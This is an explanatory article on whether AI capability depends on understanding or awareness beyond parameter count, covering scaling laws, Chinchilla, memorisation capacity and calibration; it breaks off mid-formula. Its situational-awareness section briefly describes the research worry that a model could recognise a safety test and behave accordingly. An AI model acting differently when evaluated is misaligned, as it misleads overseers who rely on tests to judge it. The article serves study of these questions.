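# Does AI capability depend on an awareness or understanding that parameter count does not capture?

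## What do awareness, understanding and parameter count mean here?

Parameter count, the usual measure of an artificial intelligence (AI) model's size, is the number of adjustable values inside the model. Developers often put it in the model's name, so an "8B" model has about eight billion parameters. Larger models have tended to do better, and researchers have fitted formulas known as scaling laws to part of that trend. But two models of the same size can differ greatly in what they can do. Some people attribute the difference to an understanding of the subject, or an awareness of the model's own situation, that parameter count doesn't capture. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by "understanding" and "awareness", which are both ambiguous. "Awareness" in particular can mean information processing or felt experience, and a system's skill at processing information is weak evidence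 that it feels anything.

### Inside a network

The models discussed here are mostly large language models, which produce text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for lay readers from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, gives the example of "unbelievable", which a model may split into "un", "believe" and "able". These models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, does a small calculation and passes a number on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes a network that processes images, in which the first layers may detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

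A parameter is one of the numbers that determine how the units calculate. Most parameters are weights, the strengths of the connections between units. Others are biases, which a unit adds to its total whatever the input. Many writers call all parameters "weights". A parameter is neither a unit nor a stored fact. *Un paramètre d’IA, qu’est-ce que c’est*, a French explainer from Clubic, points out that examining a single parameter on its own would reveal almost nothing. A value of 0.018 or −0.42 matters only because of its place among billions of others, and one piece of knowledge may depend on many of them.

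Training sets these values, which start out more or less random. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "Paris is the capital of", a good network gives "France" a high one. Loss measures how badly the predictions went. For a text of N tokens the standard formula is

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where p₁ is the probability that the network gave to the token that in fact came first, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. A token that had a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69 to the total before averaging, and a token that had 0.01 contributes 4.6, so lower is better. The training program then works out, for every parameter, which way a tiny change would push the loss, and moves the parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Developers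 afterwards go on adjusting the same parameters in what they call post-training, using worked examples or rewards for good answers. None of this has to add a single parameter.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a network. It grows with both the size of the network and the amount of text, so training a small network on a lot of text can take as much compute as training a large network on a little.

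Some models have two parameter counts. A mixture-of-experts model activates only the parts of its network, called experts, that are most relevant to the input. USCC notes that Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 has 512 experts, up from 128 in its predecessor. Describing the size of such a model requires both its total parameter count and its active count, which is the number of parameters it uses for any one token. A developer can add experts and raise the total without changing the active count, so it is not obvious which count determines whether two models are "the same size".

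A model's parameters are fixed after training, but its activations change with each input. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and each layer computes a new list from the previous one. The list at a given layer is an activation. Lee and Trott print part of a 300-number list for "cat" in *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* and compare such lists to map coordinates. Two numbers give a location on a map, and 300 numbers give a point in a 300-dimensional space, where words with similar meanings lie close together.

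Researchers study activations with two basic tools, probes and ablation. A probe is a simple test for whether activations carry a given piece of information, such as whether a sentence is true, and is usually a single direction in activation space. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Ablation means removing part of a network's activity, for instance by setting some activations to zero, to see what the network can no longer do. If the network loses one ability but keeps the others, the removed part probably contributed to that ability.

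### The count and the values

The number of parameters in a network limits which calculations it can perform, and their values determine which of those it does perform. Suppose a network has a single unit with two inputs, each either 0 or 1. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds a bias, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise, so it has three parameters. With both weights at 1 and the bias at −1.5, it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is "and". If the bias is −0.5 instead, it outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, which is "or". No values of the three parameters make it output 1 only when exactly one input is 1. A network that does this needs more units and so more parameters.

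A model with seven billion parameters has that many before training, when it produces gibberish, and the same number afterward. Everything it learns in training is in the values of those parameters. According to the University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows* page, researchers still mostly cannot give a clear account of how particular capabilities arise from particular values.

A property that parameter count misses can still lie entirely within the network. If a model understands chemistry, its understanding consists in the particular values of its parameters and the calculations that result. On this reading, "parameter count does not capture understanding" is true but fairly trivial, because parameter count does not capture the ability to spell either. To make a more interesting claim, someone would have to say which feature of the parameter values, or of the activations they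 produce, counts as understanding or awareness, and then show that capability depends on it.

Capability can also change with the conditions of use while the parameter values stay the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as what a system can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions". It finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from larger models alone. Post-training changes the parameter values, but extra computing power at the time of use, which lets a model write out intermediate steps before it answers, changes neither the values nor the parameter count. Anyone comparing two equally large models must therefore give both the same tools and time, or they will mistake longer working for deeper understanding.

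### Understanding and awareness

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) defines understanding as a grasp of how the parts of a subject relate to each other. Someone who understands a subject can handle new cases and say what would have happened had things been different, which knowing only separate facts does not allow. The paper divides understanding into three tiers. Conceptual understanding is the ability to recognise one thing under many descriptions, as when phrases in different languages all refer to the same bridge. State-of-the-world understanding connects such concepts into facts, for example that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. Principled understanding replaces a collection of facts with the rule that generates them. This definition leaves open whether understanding needs consciousness, which some philosophers think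 it does.

Awareness has a narrower technical meaning in AI safety research. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) borrow the term situational awareness from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. They use it to mean a model's skill at identifying which of its general knowledge applies to itself and its present context, and at using that knowledge when it acts. A model with a high degree of situational awareness would know that it is a machine learning system running on physical hardware, what its human supervisors are looking for, and which interface it uses to act on the world. The skill comes in degrees and shows in behaviour, and they warn readers not to confuse it with awareness in the philosophical or psychological sense.

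*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) sets a stricter standard with three conditions. The model must know in technical detail how developers build, test and deploy models like it, about as well as a human engineer does. It must be able to recognise which of those stages it is in. And its knowledge must be self-locating. In the paper's example, Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine. He now knows the fact, but he will not look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. Likewise, a model could store everything published about safety tests and never apply it to the test it is taking. Two models could hold the same facts and differ only in this respect, and their parameter counts would not show the difference.

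*Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) defines awareness more broadly, so that one notion fits robots, swarms and image classifiers as well as chatbots. On its "capacity view", awareness is a system's standing ability to process, store, retrieve and use information for goal-directed action. The paper contrasts this with a "transient" view, on which awareness is a state a system enters at a particular moment. In a language model, the standing ability would belong, roughly, to the parameters, and the momentary state to the activations.

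Meertens and colleagues lay down four requirements for any evaluation of awareness:

1. It must suit the system's domain. Crows and octopuses need different tasks, and so do delivery robots and language models.
2. It must have several dimensions, and yield a profile instead of one score. They suggest spatial, temporal, metacognitive, agentive and bodily self-awareness for a start, with robots chiefly in mind.
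3. It must work at different scales, because tests on a single drone reveal little about what the swarm can do.
4. It must predict performance on tasks while measuring general abilities, which means reliable success across varied conditions and not one lucky or memorised answer.

A thermostat is not aware by this standard, because it responds to temperature but cannot adapt its response or combine the temperature reading with other information. The framework is a proposal, and it leaves the tests and metrics for others to design. If awareness is just a set of abilities, then "capability depends on awareness" is close to true by definition. To show it empirically, one would have to measure awareness separately from the performance it is supposed to explain.

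None of these definitions mentions feeling. In 1995, the philosopher Ned Block distinguished access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness. A state is access-conscious when its content is available for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, or what it is like to be in the state. Access consciousness seems similar to the capacity view, but Meertens and colleagues point to a difference. Access is always access for some subject, whereas awareness as they define it requires no unified subject, and a swarm can have it.

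### Three claims and their evidence

A person who thinks that capability depends on an awareness which parameter count misses may be making any of three claims.

The difference claim is that models of equal size can differ in understanding or awareness. To test it, researchers need models with the same parameter count and a measure of understanding that is more than an overall test score. They could compare two snapshots of one network from different points in its training, or two networks of the same size trained on different text. The basic claim is hardly in doubt, since a network with random parameter values understands nothing. The open questions are how much fully trained models of the same size differ, and whether any test can detect the difference when their loss is the same.

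The dependence claim is that such differences cause differences in capability. Ngo and colleagues observe that a model which knows what it knows can give better-calibrated answers, and that a model which can judge its own abilities can pick the course of action more likely to succeed. These are reasons to expect an effect, but they don't measure one. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviews self-awareness, social awareness, situational awareness and metacognition (the monitoring of one's own thinking). It concludes that more aware systems "tend to exhibit higher levels of intelligent behaviors". This correlation doesn't establish the dependence claim, because it would also appear if more training, or better text, produced both the awareness and the intelligence.

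An experiment that holds size fixed, varies awareness and measures capability could settle the matter. Meertens and colleagues describe a small example from robotics by Suet Lee and colleagues (2026), who had a robot swarm do warehouse work. Depending on the run, the robots knew either which quadrant a box was in or its exact location, and could either only detect their own faults or also diagnose them. The robots were not most efficient when they had the most information. This result from one swarm in one task proves little about language models, but it shows that the dependence claim can fail and that more awareness does not always help.

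The same design has problems with language models that it does not have with a warehouse. Removing almost any large part of a network does damage, so an ablation is weak evidence unless removing an equally large part elsewhere does less damage. Extra training that adds awareness may also teach the model other things. And situational awareness can raise a test score without improving the ability being tested. Berglund and colleagues worry that a model could recognise a safety test, recall what people have published about it and behave accordingly.

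The consciousness claim is that the difference is phenomenal consciousness. Experiments on capability alone cannot establish this, because a part of the network that makes information widely available could be vital to performance whether or not the model feels anything. That also requires a theory of which physical or computational arrangements go with experience, and experts have not agreed on one. Functionalists hold that the right computations are enough for experience, so they could count facts about a network's internal organisation as evidence. Block suggested in 2025 that consciousness may also require some biological condition below the level of computation. If he is right, a language model on ordinary chips could pass every test of access and still have no experience.

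## How far does parameter count predict capability?

Parameter count predicts a language model's loss well when everything else about its training stays the same, and scaling laws describe this relationship. In practice, developers change the training data, method and computing power from one model to the next, and smaller models have often beaten larger ones.

### Two scaling laws

In an influential early study, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and measured their loss on text from the web. When the networks had plenty of text and enough training, loss followed a power law, falling by about 5% with each doubling of parameter count. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number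 of parameters.

Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger network and more text. Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into size, with N growing as compute to the power 0.73 and D only as compute to the power 0.27. Several developers took this approach, and by early 2022 there were models with 175, 280 and 530 billion parameters, all trained on around 300 billion tokens.

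Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, disagreed about the split. Working at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, they trained more than 400 networks, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, and N and D are again parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the loss added by limited size, which keeps a network with N parameters short of the ideal predictor even if its training is perfect. B/D^β is the loss added by training on only D tokens. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7,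 α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Adding parameters reduces only the size penalty, and adding text reduces only the data penalty, so lowering the loss with the least compute means reducing both together. Hoffmann and colleagues found that N and D should grow in roughly equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that well-known models such as GPT-3 had been trained on only one or two tokens per parameter.

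The disagreement came partly from how Kaplan and colleagues scheduled training and counted parameters. They used one schedule for all their runs, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. They also left out the embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, which is a large share of a small network. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) used Hoffmann's formula to simulate 20 networks at Kaplan's sizes, counted parameters Kaplan's way, and got an exponent close to 0.73. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) trained new networks with a similar setup and also came close to Kaplan's fit.

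### Gopher and Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their formula on two large models. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters. With about the same compute, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which has a quarter as many parameters, on more than four times as much text. The table shows the formula's results for both models, calculated with the published constants. Its last row gives their scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.

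| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 1 | 20 |
| Unavoidable loss, E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Size penalty, A/N^α | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data penalty, B/D^β | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| MMLU score | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Gopher's larger size lowers its loss by 0.03 relative to Chinchilla's, but its smaller amount of training text raises it by 0.09. The net difference of 0.06 means that Chinchilla gives the correct next token about 6% more probability on average. Despite this seemingly small difference, Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and did worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. On 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%.

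Some of Chinchilla's lead did not come from trading size for text. Chinchilla also had a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), a slightly different tokenizer and a slightly different mix of text. When Hoffmann and colleagues trained a 680-million-parameter network with each setup, Chinchilla's performed better. They also had only one pair of models to compare at Chinchilla's scale.

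The formula predicts loss rather than capability. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai et al., 2024) links the two with an S-shaped curve. When loss is high, a model scores about as well as random guessing, and reducing the loss barely changes its score. In the middle of the curve, a small fall in loss adds many points, and near the top the curve flattens again. The same reduction in loss can therefore raise one test score a lot and barely change another, which may be part of why some abilities seem to emerge suddenly as models grow.

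### The dispute over the constants

The published constants were wrong, although the main conclusion held. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The program that searched for the best constants had also stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. The new fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these values the predicted losses are about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so the smaller model still has the lower loss, but by half the margin that the published constants gave.

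The correction matters more to whether size alone could have brought Gopher level with Chinchilla. If a developer kept Gopher's 300 billion tokens and added parameters without limit, the published constants imply that the loss could fall no lower than 1.941, just above Chinchilla's 1.937, so no network of any size would catch up. With the corrected constants, the limit is 1.95, below Chinchilla's 1.97, and a network of roughly two trillion parameters would match Chinchilla. That network would be about thirty times Chinchilla's size and a very poor use of money. But the stronger claim, that no amount of size can make up for missing text, depends on a rounding error and a fitting program that stopped too early.

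Other checks support the rule of equal growth. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the chart data again. The uncertainty in one key exponent was more than forty times what Hoffmann and colleagues had reported, but the central estimate still had parameters and text growing together. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in the original paper differed by up to 15.2% from those they calculated from its descriptions of the networks. They refitted the formula with three versions of the counts and got about 20 tokens per parameter each time.

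It is less clear how well the formula applies beyond the models used to fit it. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a version that raises the combined penalties to another power. At the compute budgets of today's largest models, the two formulas' optimal ratios of tokens to parameters differ by a factor of 100.

### Other sources of capability

The formula includes the number of tokens but not the quality of the text. Hoffmann and colleagues expected larger datasets to help only if the text was good, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding by Bi and colleagues (2024) that better text lowers the number of tokens a model needs per parameter. The 20-to-1 rule gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but smaller models are cheaper to run. Developers therefore now train small models on far more text than the rule recommends, and such a model can match a larger one trained on less text.

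Distillation is another way to get a capable small model. A developer trains the small network to imitate a larger one's outputs, which can carry more information than ordinary text does. The small network therefore depends on the large one for its training. When Xiao and colleagues compared some models with their compressed versions, those made by distillation or pruning (deleting parts of a network) usually had less capability per parameter than the originals. For both reasons, distillation doesn't prove that the large network's size was wasted.

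Post-training changes how a model uses what it has already learned. A model trained only to predict web text may continue a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training makes it answer instead, and can make it check its steps.

Reasoning time can raise capability too. Besides writing out intermediate steps, a model can attempt a problem many times and give the most common answer. The effect shows up on ARC-AGI, a family of puzzles in which the solver sees two or three pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) lists scores on ARC-AGI-1 of 66.7% for the language model Grok-4 and 79.6% for a custom system built around it. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the scores were 16.0% and 29.4%. However, taking the most common answer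 helps only if the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one.

Sparse models, or mixtures of experts, have two parameter counts. DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model (one whose parameter values anyone can download), has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only about 37 billion for any one token. The active count determines how much arithmetic each token requires, while the total determines how much memory the model needs and how much it could in principle store. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to dense networks, which use every parameter for every token, so neither count can simply replace N. They cite work by Clark and colleagues (2022) in which adding experts helped less and less as models grew, but they suspected that it understated the benefit because every model was trained on the same amount of text.

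Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not publish the parameter counts of their leading models, so nobody outside those companies can check whether their best models are better because they are bigger. Jolicoeur-Martineau's comparison table has question marks for the sizes of Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini.

### Capability per parameter

Open-weight models do allow a check, and they have been getting better for their size. Xiao and colleagues measure this with what they call capability density:

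density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the size a reference model would need to match its score. Its density is that count divided by its actual parameter count, so a model with 2 billion parameters that scores as well as a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 3. Xiao and colleagues calculated the density of 29 open-weight models, before any post-training, from five benchmarks of knowledge, logic, mathematics and coding. They found that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, and named this trend the densing law. In their example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, matched or beat Mistral-7B, which was released four months earlier and is almost three times as large.

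Some of this growth has ordinary explanations. The effective size is calculated for a reference model trained on one trillion tokens, so a developer who trains a small model on ten trillion will get a higher density without any advance in architecture or learning methods. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the trend also depends on the benchmarks and the reference model. Choosing training text that resembles the benchmark questions will also raise the density, even if the model gets no better at anything else.

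Factual recall shows no such trend. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 on factual questions. Scores rose by about 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, and size alone accounted for about 82% of the variation in scores. If the densing law applied to facts, models of a given size would have gained about 1.3 points a month. The measured gain was 0.13 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A small model from 2026 may reason much better than one from 2023, but it doesn't seem to recall more facts.

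Parameter count predicts recall well across models from different companies and years, but it predicts reasoning well only among models that had similar training.

### A very small puzzle solver

In October 2025 Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, published an extreme case. Her Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, about a hundred-thousandth of DeepSeek R1's total, and it beat several large language models on ARC-AGI. The paper took first place in the ARC Prize's paper awards, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report, records. These are some of the scores she listed:

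| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model, its predecessor | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| Network that predicts the answer directly | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not published | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok-4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

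The model stores the puzzle, its current answer, and a set of numbers it uses as a scratchpad. It updates the scratchpad six times, revises the answer, and repeats the cycle, for up to 16 rounds of improvement. Every step uses the same two layers, which gives the model the effect of a much deeper network without the extra parameters.

There are good reasons not to expect a 7-million-parameter model to rival a general language model. The most obvious is that Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the model only on puzzles, not text, with a separate network for each kind of puzzle. It also gives one fixed answer to each input, which suits a grid puzzle but would be useless for conversation. The design transfers poorly even between puzzles. The variant that solved 87.4% of very hard Sudokus solved none of the mazes.

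Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, analysed a public copy of the model that the ARC Prize had used for verification. They found that much of its score came from outside the small network. The standard procedure makes 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, for example by rotating it or swapping its colours, and takes a vote over the answers. The model scored 40.00% with the vote and 29.25% with a single attempt. Repeated reasoning contributed less, raising accuracy from 38.25% after the first cycle to 40.50% after the last.

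Each puzzle comes with an identifier, for which the model has learned a list of numbers. When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the identifiers with a blank or random one and left the grids unchanged, accuracy fell to zero. They suggest that the identifier works as a key that retrieves a small program for that puzzle, though they did not look inside the network to confirm this. If so, the model would struggle with a new puzzle whose identifier it had not learned.

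The 7 million figure also leaves out those lists of numbers. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) describes the model as having 7 million parameters "plus task embeddings". Jolicoeur-Martineau gave every altered version of every puzzle its own list of 512 numbers. With 960 puzzles and 1,000 versions of each, the lists add nearly half a billion adjustable numbers. That makes the total about seventy times the advertised figure, though still small compared with DeepSeek R1's.

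The network's small size helped here because there was so little training data. When Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled the number of layers in the Sudoku version, accuracy dropped from 87.4% to 79.5%. She attributes this to overfitting, in which a network memorises its examples instead of learning the rule. A model trained on trillions of tokens has the opposite problem. The small network's performance still shows that some puzzles that seem to test general reasoning don't need a large network. Even with a single attempt, the small one scored 29.25%, compared with the 15.8% listed for DeepSeek R1.

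### The case for size

Parameter count is still a reasonable predictor of capability within one family of models. If a developer trains a small, a medium and a large version on the same text with the same method, the large one will usually be the best. In Hoffmann's formula, more parameters always lower the loss when D stays fixed. Doubling Chinchilla to 140 billion parameters on the same text would lower its predicted loss by about 0.017, with either the published or the corrected constants. Kaplan and colleagues also found that larger networks reach a given loss after seeing less text.

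A defender of size can add that most of the famous counterexamples compare models trained in different ways. Chinchilla beat Gopher because it was trained on far more text. A 280-billion-parameter model trained on Chinchilla's text would presumably have beaten both, but it would have needed four times as much compute as Chinchilla. Smaller models can win among those that people can afford to build, but that is no reason to think the extra parameters do nothing.

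### Does the rest need awareness to explain it?

Ordinary differences in training produce gaps between equally large models as big as those that some people attribute to awareness or understanding. For example, if one network with 70 billion parameters is trained on 300 billion tokens and another on 1.4 trillion, the published constants give predicted losses of 2.02 and 1.94, a wider gap than the one between Gopher and Chinchilla.

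Differences due to method can be just as large. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained two versions of her Sudoku network with the same 5 million parameters. One, in which each training correction reached back through only the last steps of the reasoning cycle, solved 56.5% of the test puzzles. The other, in which corrections reached back through the whole cycle, solved 87.4%. Even how a compute budget is split between parameters and training data counts as a method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) expresses the switch from Kaplan's split to Hoffmann's as an equivalent saving in compute. For Gopher, the corrected constants imply that a network with 47 billion parameters, trained on 890 billion tokens, would have reached the same predicted loss with about half the compute.

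So text, method and compute can explain differences this large without adding awareness. The Tiny Recursive Model provides a little more evidence for this. It was trained only on grids and labels, so it could not have learned what it is or who is testing it, yet it outscored language models trained on a great deal of text about AI.

This doesn't show that understanding is irrelevant. One pupil may do better than another in an exam mostly because she had more hours of teaching, but the teaching may have helped by giving her an understanding of the subject. Similarly, more and better text might improve a network by giving it an understanding of how things are related. Scaling laws relate what goes into training to the resulting loss, but they don't describe how training produces that loss.

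## What do parameters store, and do larger models know what they do not know?

Parameter count predicts factual recall well because facts take up space. A model can work out 17 × 23 from a rule, but it has to store the year a particular museum opened in its parameters. Experiments with invented facts give a fairly good estimate of how much a model can store. Parameter count is a much poorer guide to whether a model can tell what it knows from what it doesn't.

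### How much fits

Researchers measure a network's storage in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Researchers train the network on random material, which it can only memorise, and then calculate how many bits of the material it has kept.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people. A program picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer at random and turned them into English sentences. Suppose a trained network has to complete a sentence about where Anya Forger studied, and it gives the right university, one of 300, a probability of p. The amount it has stored about that university is

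bits stored = log₂(300 × p)

If the network is certain of the right university out of 300, it has stored 8.2 bits. If it gives the right one a probability of 0.5, it has stored 7.2 bits, and if it gives all 300 the same probability, it has stored nothing. A full biography contains 47.6 bits, not counting the name. Allen-Zhu and Li added up the bits for everyone and divided the total by the number of parameters.

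The networks tested had between 1 million and half a billion parameters. When training presented each fact 1,000 times, the best networks stored about 2 bits of information per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With only 100 presentations, the figure dropped to about 1. The depth and width of the network hardly mattered.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings instead of biographies. Each string had 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. They trained each network on larger and larger sets of strings until the total amount it memorized stopped rising. A network with 6.9 million parameters reached its limit at about 25 million bits. Across networks of 100,000 to 20 million parameters, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

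The two figures measure different things. The 3.6 figure is a capacity for storing noise word for word, and every memorised bit counts towards it. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks also had to learn how the English sentences work, which uses parameters but is not counted in their calculation. But what those networks stored is usable. After some further training, they can answer questions such as "What is Anya Forger's birthday?" rather than only recite a string. The networks also saw their data a different number of times. At the settings Morris and colleagues used, a network sees each string tens of thousands of times when the set is just large enough to fill its capacity, compared with 1,000 times for each biography.

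*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris's method but had networks memorise random labels, and measured a capacity of 0.78 bits per parameter. So a capacity figure means little without a description of what the network stored.

The number of parameters matters more to a model's capacity than the precision of each one. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision from 16 bits to 32, capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding the parameters of their trained networks to 8 bits lost almost no capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

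### What a billion parameters could hold

At these rates, a model with 1 billion parameters could hold:

| Material | Bits per parameter | Total | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts presented 1,000 times | 2 | 250 megabytes | about 40 million of the biographies |
| Facts presented 100 times | 1 | 125 megabytes | about 20 million of the biographies |
| Random token strings | 3.6 | 450 megabytes | about 5 million strings of 64 tokens |

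The first two rows depend on the rate holding at twice the size of the largest network Allen-Zhu and Li tested. The third is much less certain because it depends on the rate holding at fifty times the size of Morris's largest network.

Even at the highest rate, a model can store only a small fraction of the text it trains on. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could keep about one bit for every 500 tokens, so it has to discard almost everything specific to a passage. Morris and colleagues found that networks trained on real text start to learn general patterns once they reach their storage capacity.

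The share of a model's capacity that holds useful facts depends on its training. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed biographies with seven times as much junk text and presented each useful fact 100 times. The networks stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Putting a marker in front of every useful passage, similar to the web address of a Wikipedia page, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Networks with the same number of parameters can therefore differ tenfold in how much useful knowledge they store, depending on whether the useful training text was marked.

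Results for real facts are much like those for the invented ones. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that recall rises steadily with model size. It sorts its questions into seven tiers of obscurity, and larger models can answer questions from more obscure tiers. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters only 41%, which suggests that the total count matters more. That fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a network with 32 experts held only about 1.3 times less knowledge than an ordinary one, although it used just 8.8% of its parameters for each token. Letting models reason before they answered raised scores by 2.3 percentage points on average, but did not help with the most obscure facts.

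But that test scores both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, scored 73.5%, and its successors 4.7 and 4.8 scored 67.6% and 61.9%. Estimating size from these scores would imply that the model shrank from about 1.3 trillion parameters to 236 billion. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* attributes the drop mostly to later versions declining to answer more often. If so, they lost points for what may have been better judgement.

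### Knowing whether one knows

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. But calibration alone isn't enough to be useful. A model that gets 40% of exam questions right and reports 40% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence doesn't show which answers are right. *Agentic Large Language Models* therefore distinguishes calibration from sensitivity, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A model needs sensitivity to abstain well, meaning to decline the questions it would get wrong and answer the rest.

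Suppose two models each answer 40 of 100 test questions correctly, an accuracy of 40%. The first answers 50 wrongly and says "I don't know" to 10. The second answers 15 wrongly and says "I don't know" to 45. When the first model gives an answer, it is right 44% of the time, compared with 73% for the second. The second is far more useful to anyone who can't check the answers.

On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave accurate descriptions 38.80% of the time, but Llama gave false ones 30.00% of the time and Gemma 58.67%. The models are nearly the same size and seem to know about the same amount, so neither size nor knowledge explains the difference in false descriptions.

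*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) examined whether the probabilities that three language models gave to their answers matched how often they were right, and concluded that they did not. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, provided that the questions were in the right format. For open questions, the researchers had a model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. They also trained models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question before seeing any proposed answer. The models did this well, and the ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, although calibration was poorer there. The predicted probability of knowing the answer also rose, as it should,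 when the researchers supplied a relevant document.

Results still depend on how researchers measure a model's confidence. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a model's stated confidence and its token probabilities measure different things, and the stated confidence is mostly too high.

### AA-Omniscience

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, scored wrong answers and abstentions separately. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The benchmark has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering, each with one short answer. Models get no search tools, and the instructions tell them that it is better to admit ignorance than to get the answer wrong. Another model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Besides accuracy, the benchmark has two main measures:

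hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

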